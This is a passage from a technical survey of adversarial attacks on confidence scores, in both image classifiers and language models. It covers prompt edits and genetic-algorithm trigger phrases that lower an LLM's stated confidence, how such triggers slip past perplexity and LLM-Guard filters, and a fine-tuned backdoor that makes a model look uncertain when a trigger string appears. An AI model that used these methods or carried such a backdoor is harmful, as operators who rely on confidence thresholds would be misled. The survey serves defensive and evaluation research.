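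The damage could hardly have been worse. If a fraction $e$ of all answers is wrong and all of them outrank the right ones, the error rate at coverage $a$ is $\min(1,e/a)$. This is the selection bound from the first section, except that the operator's own acceptance rule now does the selecting. The average over all coverages is

$$\int_0^1\min\Big(1,\frac{e}{a}\Big)\,da=e\Big(1+\ln\frac{1}{e}\Big)$$

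which is 55.8% for $e=0.223$.

The attack also reached the limit on SelectiveNet, a type of network that learns during training which inputs to decline. One version answered 77.8% of the images in a ten-class test and got 0.67% of those wrong. After the attack, the error rate at the same coverage was 8.29%. The network was wrong on 6.46% of all images, so the highest possible rate, with every error among the accepted answers, was $6.46/77.8$, or 8.30%.

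Black-box attacks did less damage even with changes ten times as large. They raised the average error rate to 30% for EfficientNet and 46% for ResNet-50, another common network. The stand-ins were ten other copies of ResNet-50, which probably explains why the attacks worked better on that network.

Some of the reported changes may be too small to use in practice. With $\varepsilon=0.0005$, a white-box attack raised EfficientNet's average error rate to 29%. But ordinary image files store each colour value in 255 steps, and this change is about an eighth of a step, so saving the image would erase it. A change of 0.005 is slightly more than one step.

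### Why monitoring accuracy doesn't reveal the attack

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a company that lends money to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to ruin the company raises the model's confidence in applicants who will default and lowers it for those who will repay. The company can't detect the tampering by monitoring the model's accuracy, because every prediction is the same as before. The changes are also smaller than those an ordinary attack needs, which makes them harder to detect.

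This assumes that the company measures accuracy over all its predictions. In the SelectiveNet experiment, errors among accepted answers became twelve times as common, and a lender could notice such an increase because it would eventually learn which of its loans had defaulted. Staff often check only the low-confidence cases, which keeps the attack hidden longer because it has moved the errors out of that group. A large attack also shifts the distribution of confidence scores, which an operator can monitor without knowing any correct answers. Monitoring error rates or confidence scores would not catch an attacker who alters only a few inputs.

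Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an operator who monitors calibration may withdraw a model whose calibration suddenly looks wrong. An attacker who only wants to shut down the service could therefore spoil the model's calibration.

The need for true labels limits large-scale attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that an attacker could get these labels from another accurate model, or do without them by raising confidence in every "approve" decision and lowering it in every "reject" decision.

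### Four forms of the attack

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) reports the broadest set of experiments. Let $x$ be the original image, $\tilde x$ the altered one, and $k$ the class the model predicts for $x$. The attacker must keep $k$ as the predicted class and $\tilde x$ within a fixed distance of $x$. The attack can take four forms.

- **Underconfidence.** The attacker minimises $p_k(\tilde x)-\max_{j\neq k}p_j(\tilde x)$, the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up.
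- **Overconfidence.** The attacker minimises $1-p_k(\tilde x)$, which pushes confidence towards 1.
- **Maximum miscalibration.** The attacker applies the overconfidence attack to wrong answers and the underconfidence attack to right ones. This has the same aim as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack.
- **Random confidence.** The attacker draws a random target between $1/K$ and 1 for each image and moves the score towards it.

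Only maximum miscalibration requires knowing which answers are right.

The main experiments used Square Attack, a black-box method that needs the model's probabilities but no access to its internals. It changes square patches of the image at random positions and keeps a change if the objective improves and the answer stays the same. Each colour value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 13 steps out of 255, and the attack could make up to 1,000 attempts per image.

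Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and Vision Transformer (ViT) classifiers on 500 test images from each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101 contain images of everyday objects in about 100 classes each, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after each form of attack.

| Images and model | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random | Median queries, maximum |
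|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 | 42 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 | 63 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 | 287 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 | 270 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 | 102 |
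| GTSRB, ViT | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 | 88 |

The ECE barely reflects the harm the overconfidence attack can do, and in four of the six cases the attack even lowered it. These models were mostly right and somewhat underconfident, so raising all their scores brought the average closer to their accuracy. If every score is 1, the ECE equals the error rate, which is 0.119 for ResNet on CIFAR-100. But every error then passes any acceptance threshold, so an attacker who wants errors to go unchecked has fully succeeded.

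The random attack doesn't seem to have worked as designed. The ECE for ResNet on CIFAR-100 was 0.558, but it would have been about 0.39 if the scores had landed on targets spread evenly between 0.01 and 1. In the published pseudocode, the attack stops early only if the score exactly equals its target or the objective falls below 0.01, by which point the score has moved nearly as far as it can. The scores therefore probably overshot most of their targets. Right answers usually start with high scores and so get lower targets, and overshooting those would make the result resemble maximum miscalibration.

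Lowering confidence is easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that started near 0.90 confidence, lowering ResNet's score by ten points took a median of 6 queries, and raising it took 31. For ViT, the figures were 9 and 884. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports the same asymmetry for Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of their parameters to estimate uncertainty. High-confidence errors, which an exploiter most wants, are therefore harder to produce.

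### The highest possible calibration error

Obadinma and colleagues also derive how large the ECE can become when the answers stay fixed. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy. The attacker can raise the confidence of every wrong answer to 1. For right answers, the lowest possible confidence is $1/K$, because the predicted class must have the highest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1. (At exactly $1/K$ all the classes tie, so an attack can approach this value but not quite reach it.)

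All the answers now fall into two bins. One holds the wrong answers, a share $1-q$ of the total, with accuracy 0 and confidence 1. The other holds the right answers, a share $q$, with accuracy 1 and confidence $1/K$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ECE}=(1-q)\,|0-1|+q\,\Big|1-\frac1K\Big|=1-\frac qK$$

For a model with 90% accuracy and four classes, this is $0.1+0.9\times0.75=0.775$. With 100 classes it is $0.1+0.9\times0.99=0.991$.

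Most of this error comes from right answers with low scores. Confident errors contribute only $1-q$, or 0.1 in both examples, however many classes there are. An ECE near 1 would mostly mean that an operator rejects many correct answers and has to pay people to check them.

The measured values are well below the limit. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, the limit is 0.991 and the maximum attack reached 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attempts. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, identify a flaw in the underconfidence objective. The objective is satisfied once the top two classes tie, even if each has a probability of 0.5 and the other 98 have none. If confidence in every right answer stopped at 0.5, the ECE would be $1-q/2$, or 0.56, close to the measured 0.606.

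Dang and colleagues instead minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities $p_j$ from a uniform distribution, $\sum_j p_j\log(Kp_j)$, which is zero only when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

They also argue that more accurate models are more vulnerable. This follows for underconfidence attacks, because when every score is $1/K$ the ECE is $q-1/K$, which grows with the accuracy $q$. Their formula for overconfidence attacks also grows with accuracy, but it cannot be right for the ECE as defined here, because it gives an ECE of $1-1/K$ for a model that is always right and always fully confident, when the true value is zero.

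### Detection, retraining and recalibration

Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors designed for ordinary adversarial images. They measured success by AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. On CIFAR-100, the best detector scored 0.998 against the ordinary Square Attack, 0.902 against its underconfidence version and 0.781 against its overconfidence version. A second detector scored 1.00, 0.705 and 0.523 against the same three attacks. White-box overconfidence attacks were much easier to detect. The second detector scored 0.94 to 0.99 against them on all three image collections.

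They then tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are some of the results for ResNet on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Misleading the attacker's search | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
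| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

*Temperature scaling*, the standard way to recalibrate a classifier, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The operator picks the constant that works best on ordinary data. Temperature scaling improved calibration before the attack but did not protect against it, because the attacker can target the rescaled scores just as easily.

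*Adversarial training* adds attacked images to the training data. In this test it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and still left a large error. Surprisingly, training on the calibration attacks themselves helped less than training on ordinary attacks. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a network trained on ordinary attacks had no advantage over a normal one at $\varepsilon=0.005$, but at $\varepsilon=0.0005$ its average error rate rose only to 14%, half the normal network's rate.

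Emde and colleagues report results more favourable to adversarial training. Their white-box attack changed each colour value by at most two steps out of 255 and raised the calibration error of a normally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 0.037 to 0.472. An adversarially trained version was worse calibrated to begin with, but the worst of their attacks of this size raised its error only from 0.090 to 0.135.

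*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) proposes training on altered images that a model classifies correctly but with low confidence. This deals with underconfidence, which ordinary adversarial training neglects.

The defence that misleads the attacker's search adjusts the model's reported scores so that attacks that rely on querying the model search in the wrong direction. It should not stop a white-box attacker, who doesn't need the reported scores. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a similar effect in text classifiers. Models with extreme confidence scores seemed to resist attacks because the scores disrupted the attacker's search, but recalibrating the scores removed most of this resistance.

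Obadinma and colleagues propose *compression scaling*, which divides the range of confidence into bins and maps each bin to a narrower range of higher scores. They reason that an accurate classifier should rarely be unsure, so a low score probably comes from an attack. Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six tests.

This low ECE is misleading. A model with 88% accuracy that reports full confidence in every answer has an ECE of only 0.12, even though its confidence carries no information about any particular answer. Compression scaling moves scores toward full confidence but largely preserves their order, so the wrong answers still have the highest scores after a maximum miscalibration attack. An operator who accepts only the most confident answers would still accept those errors.

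Combining models is only a partial defence. Black-box underconfidence attacks prepared on ViT raised ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104, and white-box attacks raised it to 0.196. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged the two networks' probabilities, the black-box attack raised their combined ECE from 0.028 to 0.091. Galil and El-Yaniv found that averaging ten copies of ResNet-50 helped against very small changes but made little difference at $\varepsilon=0.005$.

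### Bounds on what an attacker can do

A defence that survives known attacks may fail against a better attack. *Certification* is instead an attempt to calculate the worst result of any change up to a given size. The size is usually the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A 224 by 224 colour image has about 150,000 of these values, so changing each by two steps out of 255 gives a distance of about 3.0. The larger changes that Obadinma and colleagues allowed could reach a distance of 19.

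Emde and colleagues start from *randomised smoothing*. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and combines the results. If the classifications agree strongly enough, a theorem guarantees that no change within a radius $R$ can alter the combined answer. A further result gives a lower limit $l_n$ and an upper limit $u_n$ on the confidence for image $n$ after any such change.

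These limits lead directly to a bound on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness. The worst an attacker can do is to push right answers down to their lower limits and wrong answers up to their upper limits:

$$\text{Brier score}\le\frac1N\Big(\sum_{n\ \text{right}}(1-l_n)^2+\sum_{n\ \text{wrong}}u_n^2\Big)$$

The ECE is harder to bound because a small change in confidence can move an answer into a different bin. Emde and colleagues treat the problem as a search over all ways of assigning answers to bins, with each score kept within its limits, and solve it numerically to get what they call the *approximate certified calibration error*. The solver might miss the worst assignment, so the true worst case could be higher, and only the Brier bound is a strict guarantee.

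They computed the bounds for radii from 0.05 to 3.0. The table shows calibration results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The last column gives results for the better of two methods that train the model against calibration attacks.

| Radius | Answers provably right | Approximate worst ECE | With calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
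| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

On images of this size, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of about 4.6 steps out of 255 in every colour value. At this radius, the approximate worst case is little better than the results for undefended models in the attacks above. The bounds also cover only answers that the attacker provably cannot change, and fewer answers qualify as the radius grows. Calibration training had little effect on ImageNet.

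The method also requires a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate than an ordinary one. Stronger noise improves the bounds at large radii but worsens them at small radii.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, developed a much cheaper method for medical images that works with existing classifiers and requires no retraining. It bounds the calibration error in each confidence bin separately, for changes up to a distance $R$:

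$$\text{error in bin }k\ \le\ \text{measured error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR$$

The second term is a margin for measuring the error on only $m_k$ images, and $\alpha=0.05$ is the accepted chance that this margin is too small. In the third term, $L_k$ is the maximum rate at which confidence changes with the input for any image in the bin. For example, if the measured error is 0.05 on 100 images, with $L_k=2$ and $R=0.1$, the bound is $0.05+0.14+0.20=0.39$.

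This bound is an estimate more than a guarantee, because Fillioux and colleagues compute the rate of change at the original image, and confidence may change faster nearby. The formula also doesn't account for answers that an attack changes, so it best suits pure calibration attacks. In tests with $R=0.1$ on eight sets of medical images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of the bins. But it was loose, differing from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average for two of the three transformer models they tested. It held less often on three further datasets, whose test images differed from those used to compute the bound. For one network, it held in only 23% to 57% of the bins.

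The radius is also very small. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 0.1 spread evenly would change each value by less than a tenth of a step on the 0-to-255 scale. Neither method gives a useful bound for changes as large as those in Obadinma and colleagues' experiments.

### What carries over to text

An attacker cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Dang and colleagues studied the same difficulty in classifiers that label the points of a network, such as accounts linked by bank transfers. A fraudster can add or remove links to an account but cannot add a fraction of one. Trading with trusted accounts, for instance, might make the model more confident that a fraudulent account is legitimate.

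These discrete changes made the attack harder, because changing a single link often changed the answer. On 100 test points, a method adapted from ordinary attacks succeeded on 76 and lowered confidence by 0.29 on average. The improved method of Dang and colleagues predicts which links will change the answer and explores several combinations at once. It succeeded on all 100 and lowered confidence by 0.36. Even changing links at random lowered confidence by 0.24. The effect on calibration was much smaller than for images. On one citation network, the ECE of a recalibrated model rose from about 0.06 to 0.13.

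Text offers far more possible changes. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, there are $6^{20}$ versions, or almost 4 quadrillion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained the first classifiers that were provably robust to every combination of substitutes from a fixed list. On film reviews, these were 75% accurate under attack, compared with 8% for a normally trained model. The guarantee covers the classifier's answer but not its confidence.

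Later methods adapt randomised smoothing to text. *AdaptDel* (2025) measures an attack's size by how many words or characters it inserts, deletes or replaces, and *CluCERT* (2025) averages over versions of a sentence with some words replaced. Both certify which label the model chooses from a fixed set. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) comes closer to what an operator with an acceptance threshold needs. It certifies that a score stays on the same side of a threshold when text and an image are altered together, but it does not bound calibration error either.

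The attacks carry over most directly to multiple-choice questions. If a language model's confidence is the probability of the option it picks, the model is a classifier. With four options and 90% accuracy, its highest possible ECE is again 0.775. Open-ended answers have no fixed $K$, so the token probabilities of a correct answer can be close to zero, which raises the limit to 1. The limit is also 1 for verbal confidence, even with four options, because a model can pick an option and then state that its chance of being right is 0%.

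Keeping the answer fixed is also a looser condition for open-ended text, because a reply can change its wording and still mean the same thing. This gives the attacker more freedom but requires some way to compare meanings. Changing the score may not be hard, since ordinary differences in the prompt greatly changed the scores of fixed answers in Kim and Kang's experiment. But they supplied the answers themselves and only measured the scores. A real attacker would have to find wording that changes the score when the model is also free to change its answer.

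## Attacks on the confidence a language model states

Verbal confidence is part of the model's reply, so anything in the prompt can influence it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how far small edits to a prompt can push verbal confidence down. (Both also worked on *Calibration Attacks*, the study of image classifiers in the previous section.)

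They give the example of a lawyer who uses a language model to sort through past cases and closely reads only those the model marks as relevant with high confidence. An opponent who can edit the database could reword the important cases so that the model's confidence falls below the lawyer's threshold. The lawyer may then miss them.

### How the attacks search for a lower score

The prompts in these experiments have up to three parts. A *system prompt* from the operator explains the task and how to report confidence, a worked example shows the expected kind of reply, and the user's question follows. The attacker edits one part and leaves the others alone. If $z(x)$ is the confidence the model states when that part reads $x$, the attacker looks for a new version $\hat x$ that solves

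$$\min_{\hat x}\ z(\hat x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{sim}(x,\hat x)\ge 0.8$$

Here sim is a separate language model's score for how similar the two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. This is the underconfidence form of the calibration attack, except that the answer may change.

Obadinma and Zhu tried four ways of editing the text. Two first rank the words by how much the score falls when each is left out, and then work down the list. One of these replaces words with synonyms, and the other also introduces small misspellings. A third method goes through the words and substitutes, moves or deletes them at random. The fourth adds common typing errors, up to 25 times. All four keep an edit only if it lowers the score and the text stays similar enough, and they stop as soon as the answer changes. They need only the model's replies, so they work on commercial models.

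The similarity test is a weak guarantee that the meaning stays the same. For example, deleting the word "except" from an exam question reverses its meaning but changes little else.

### Results for edited questions

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with 200 questions from each of three collections. MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams, TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of common-sense reasoning.

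As a control, Obadinma and Zhu used film-review sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, without regard to confidence. Average confidence fell by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that verbal confidence is fairly robust to such text, but stable confidence is a problem if accuracy falls. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped from 100% to about 86%. When it gave its answer and score together, its average confidence fell only from 92.7 to 90.4, so it went from underconfident by 7 points to overconfident by 4.

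Attacks aimed at the confidence score had a larger effect, lowering it on 3% to 84.5% of questions, depending on the model, collection, attack and way of asking for confidence. Where the score fell, it fell by nearly 20 points on average. The table shows the synonym attack's results for each way of asking, averaged over both models and all three collections.

| How the model reports confidence | Average score before | Questions affected | Average drop, all questions |
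|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | 83.8 | 9.8% | 3.5 |
| After reasoning step by step | 91.7 | 12.4% | 2.0 |
| For every step, then combined | 70.0 | 52.6% | 11.7 |
| Average over three samples | 91.4 | 42.5% | 5.9 |

Scoring every step makes a model less overconfident, but it was also the easiest method to attack. The figure for the average over three samples probably overstates the attack's success. The samples are partly random, so the score varies even when the prompt doesn't, and an attacker who keeps every edit that coincides with a lower score will seem to make progress even if the edits have no effect. When Obadinma and Zhu added random words to the system prompt, this score changed on 48% to 91% of questions, although its average across questions moved by less than 2 points.

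The two simplest methods resisted the attack largely because their scores hardly change with the question. Both models rarely state a confidence below 50%. When the researchers deleted a question's words one by one, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even with most of the words gone. A model that always reported 95% confidence would be immune to these attacks, but its score would be useless.

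Larger models were vulnerable too. Two of the attacks lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 38% and 47% of questions, by 11 to 12 points when they worked. The same attacks lowered Llama-3-70B's confidence on 27% and 33% of questions, by 13 to 14 points. GPT-4o's confidence score averaged about 89 when it gave its answer and score together, so a drop of this size could take a typical answer below an acceptance threshold of 0.8 (80 points).

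The expected calibration error (ECE) rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o and in 10 of 24 for Llama-3-70B. For GPT-4o, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.10 to a rise of 0.13. The maximum miscalibration attack raised the ECE of image classifiers by far more, between 0.28 and 0.55. Both language models were overconfident on many of the questions, so lowering their confidence sometimes improved their calibration.

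### Attacks on the operator's instructions

An edited system prompt or worked example can affect every user of a system, whereas an edited question affects only one answer. For instance, a developer might copy worked examples from a public database that an attacker has altered. System prompts and worked examples also proved easier to attack than questions. The table again shows the synonym attack, but only for the first two ways of reporting confidence.

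| Edited part | Questions affected | Average drop, all questions | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 11.1% | 2.8 | 11.2% | 24.0% |
| System prompt | 24.3% | 5.9 | 21.8% | 30.4% |
| Worked example | 27.0% | 4.5 | 27.3% | 43.0% |

Some of the difference may come from how much text the attacker can edit. The system prompt also contains the instructions for reporting confidence, so damaging it may simply make the task unclear.

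Obadinma and Zhu also looked for short trigger phrases that lower confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. They used a *genetic algorithm*, a search modelled on natural selection. It starts with random phrases, measures how much each one lowers confidence on a sample of questions, keeps the best, and makes new phrases by combining and randomly changing the others. After 20 to 50 generations, the researchers tested the best phrase on new questions. A second version uses another language model to write and combine the phrases, so that they read like ordinary sentences.

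| Text added to the system prompt | Average drop, Llama-3-8B | Average drop, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words about confidence | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Trigger phrase | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| Readable trigger phrase | 3.4 | 6.7 |

The results varied widely around these averages. The largest drop was 29.5 points, for Llama on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning. The trigger phrases also changed 56% of Llama's correct answers, but random words changed 45% of them, so most of that effect did not depend on the search.

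An attacker who can write in the prompt may not need these subtler attacks. In a separate test, a plain request for a low score, added to the question, lowered confidence by more than 60 points in both models when they gave the answer and score together. The same request in the system prompt lowered it by 50 points for Llama and 29 for GPT-3.5. But a person or filter is less likely to notice the subtler attacks.

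### Do the attacks need to change the answer?

The drops in confidence above partly reflect changed answers. Averaged over all four ways of reporting confidence, the attack that substitutes, moves and deletes words changed 42% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. A lower score may be appropriate for a new answer, and if the edit changed the question's meaning, the new answer may be correct. Where the answer stayed the same, confidence often barely changed. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the synonym attack lowered the affected scores by 19.3 points overall, but by only 0.2 points where the answer did not change.

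This comparison makes pure calibration attacks look harder than they are. The attacks stop when the answer changes, so the only answers left unchanged are those that no attempted edit could change. Obadinma and Zhu therefore reran the strongest word-level attack, rejecting any edit that changed the answer.

| Attack | Questions affected | Average drop, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer may change | 42.5% | 7.6 |
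| Answer must stay the same | 39.0% | 7.1 |

The second attack was almost as effective, so an attacker can lower the model's stated confidence in an answer that it chose itself and keeps. Kim and Kang's experiment had left open whether this was possible. The consequences for the lawyer would be similar either way, because a relevant case would fall below the threshold.

Token-probability confidence moved less than verbal confidence under these attacks. For Llama it fell by at most 6 points on average, and on StrategyQA it rose slightly in every test while verbal confidence fell by 16 to 23 points. An operator could treat a widening gap between the two scores as a sign of tampering, but would get many false alarms because the scores were almost unrelated even before the attacks, with correlations mostly between −0.2 and 0.3.

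### Raising confidence

All of these searches try to lower confidence, although raising it on wrong answers is usually more dangerous. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks that raise confidence are possible but have less room to do so, since the models already report high scores. That is true on average, but an attacker may need only a small increase. For example, raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.85 to 0.95 is enough to pass a threshold of 0.9.

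Their own data include some upward shifts. They tested twelve short additions to the question, some of which stated how confident the user was. When the models gave the answer and score together, both reported about 75% on average if the user claimed to be 75% confident, and about 52% if the user claimed 50%. When GPT-3.5 scored each reasoning step, a claim of complete certainty raised its average from 69 to 97. GPT-3.5 seems to have copied the user's number, which would make its scores very easy to inflate.

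*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this. It reports that cues about attitude in a prompt consistently raised the models' stated confidence, while the correlation between stated confidence and the models' internal scores fell. Telling the models to match their stated confidence to their internal probabilities had no significant effect, so an operator can't rely on such an instruction to undo the inflation.

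The strongest evidence that an attacker can get wrong answers accepted comes from models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that changes a model's confidence without changing any character of its answer. In the worst case, 84.8% of the wrong answers that a confidence threshold had rejected passed it after the attack. The paper concludes that a threshold under attack can be worse than none. The attack still worked, though less well, when the researchers also limited how far the model's next-token probabilities could shift. The attack targets token-probability confidence, so it doesn't directly show how easily verbal confidence rises, but it does show that keeping the answer fixed hardly limits an attacker.

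Attackers can also make a model give a new wrong answer with high stated confidence. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) misleads AI agents by adding a single true statement to what they read. The researchers tried up to ten versions per question and recorded how often the resulting errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.8. On medical questions, every successful attack on a model called Luna produced an error with at least that confidence. GPT-5.4-nano changed its answer more often but was much less confident in its errors. The number of successful attacks therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many errors would pass a confidence threshold. Larger models were not consistently safer. On medical questions, the attack succeeded more often against the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 than against the 14-billion one, but a smaller share of the errors were confident. For Qwen2.5,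 the success rate hardly changed with size and the share of confident errors rose.

### Reasoning models

Obadinma and Zhu's detailed results are for models that reason at length before answering only when prompted to. Promptfoo's *LLM Confidence Deception*, an entry in the security company's catalogue of attacks, lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 among the models Obadinma and Zhu evaluated, but gives no figures for it.

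*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on six datasets under ordinary conditions and found that long reasoning made their confidence more accurate. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested reasoning models while an opponent pressed them over several turns to abandon correct answers. Their confidence scores clustered around 93% to 95% whether the answers were right or wrong, and a right answer received a higher confidence score than a wrong one only 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

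The researchers also tried a defence that uses confidence to decide which answers to protect. It failed because it protected high-confidence answers, which were already stable, and left the vulnerable ones unprotected. They suggest that writing a long justification makes a model highly confident, whatever the quality of the answer. The models don't appear to have stated these confidence scores themselves, so the result applies only indirectly to verbal confidence.

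### Defences

Obadinma and Zhu used the readable trigger phrases on Llama-3-8B to test several defences designed against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. One defence paraphrases the prompt to try to destroy the trigger. Another, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the replies.

Even without an attack, paraphrasing changed the stated confidence on 34% to 92% of questions, and SmoothLLM changed it on 72% to 100%. Testing whether either defence weakens the trigger therefore requires comparing prompts with and without the trigger after applying the same defence. The table shows this comparison, using the published averages for three ways of reporting confidence on three collections.

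| Defence | Further drop caused by the trigger | Largest change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points | none |
| Paraphrasing | 8.7 points | 24.8 points |
| SmoothLLM | 1.9 points | 14.4 points |

Paraphrasing, used as a defense, made the attack stronger. When Llama gave its answer and score together on medical questions, the trigger alone lowered its confidence by less than 1 point, but after paraphrasing, the trigger lowered it by 34 points, possibly because the paraphrase turned a vague hint into a clearer instruction. SmoothLLM offered some protection by halving the trigger's effect, but an operator would have to recalibrate the scores and run the model more times.

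The other two defences try to detect the attack. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and LLM-Guard screens prompts for suspicious content. The perplexity filter never rejected a clean prompt, but it caught more than half of the successful attacks in only one of nine settings. LLM-Guard also caught more than half in only one setting, and it rejected up to 12% of clean prompts. Triggers that read like normal sentences are hard to catch this way.

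Changing how the model reports confidence didn't help much either. Obadinma and Zhu had the model rate an answer in a separate step, without telling it the answer was its own, much as *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* recommends. The attacks still lowered Llama's confidence by 8.6 points on average and GPT-3.5's by 2.8. The attacked question can influence the second step too.

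A more promising approach is to intervene inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated stated confidence in two chat models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Adjusting these components while the models were running improved calibration substantially on three datasets. Nobody seems to have tested this against an attacker who tries to change the stated confidence. An attacker with access to the model could also use the same kind of control. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the models' internal activity that controls stated confidence. Pushing the activity forward or backward along this direction raised or lowered the confidence, roughly in proportion to the strength of the push.

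### A confidence score as feedback for attackers

Publishing a score also helps attackers who want to change the answer. Someone who sees only the answer learns little from an edit until the answer changes, but a falling score shows that an edit is working and is worth building on. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) introduced an attack of this kind, which asks the model for its confidence and uses the reply to choose word substitutions. On three datasets and two small open models, it reports better results than earlier word-substitution attacks that use only the answer. The many changed answers in Obadinma and Zhu's experiments came from the same kind of search. Withholding the score might not prevent these attacks, since a user can often just ask the model how confident it is, and it would deprive honest users of a warning about doubtful answers. Reporting confidence in words wouldn't help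 much, because the attacks were about as effective when models chose from seven phrases such as "very certain". Limiting how many near-identical prompts a customer can send would probably be a better compromise, since the search depends on trying many versions of one question.

Asking a model for a confidence score may also make it easier to persuade. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested whether models keep their answers when someone argues against them over several rounds. Asking for a score with each answer had this effect in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Confidence also tended to decline over several rounds before a model gave in. A persuader could use that decline to tell which arguments are working, but an operator who monitors the scores could stop the conversation before the answer changes.

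## Models trained to misreport their uncertainty

Someone who trains or supplies a model can use training to make it misreport its confidence, without tampering with any input. Researchers have demonstrated two versions. In one, a hidden phrase makes a language model look unsure of its answers. In the other, an institution lowers a model's confidence for people it would rather not serve.

### A hidden trigger for uncertainty

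A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Most backdoors change the model's output. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built what they believed was the first backdoor to target a language model's confidence instead.

Their attacker downloads an open model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contain the trigger. The model first answers all the questions normally, and the training then treats these answers as correct, which discourages the model from changing them. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to option $k$ out of $K$, let $y$ be its original answer, and let $U$ be the distribution in which all options are equally likely. For a question with the trigger, the training minimises

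$$\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p)-\log p_y$$

The first term pulls the probabilities towards equality, the second favours the original answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Only the second term applies to questions without the trigger.

Apart from a constant, the sum equals $-\sum_k(\lambda/K+\mathbb{1}[k=y])\log p_k$, which is smallest when each $p_k$ is proportional to its weight. The original answer therefore gets probability $(1+\lambda/K)/(1+\lambda)$. With six options and $\lambda=9$, this is 0.25, and every other option gets 0.15. The model still picks the same answer, but a confidence of 0.25 would fall below almost any acceptance threshold.

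Zeng and colleagues tried three kinds of trigger. The first is a short fixed string inserted just before "Answer:". The second changes "Answer:" to "The answer is", which is unlikely to look suspicious. For the third, GPT-4 rewrites the instructions in the style of Shakespeare.

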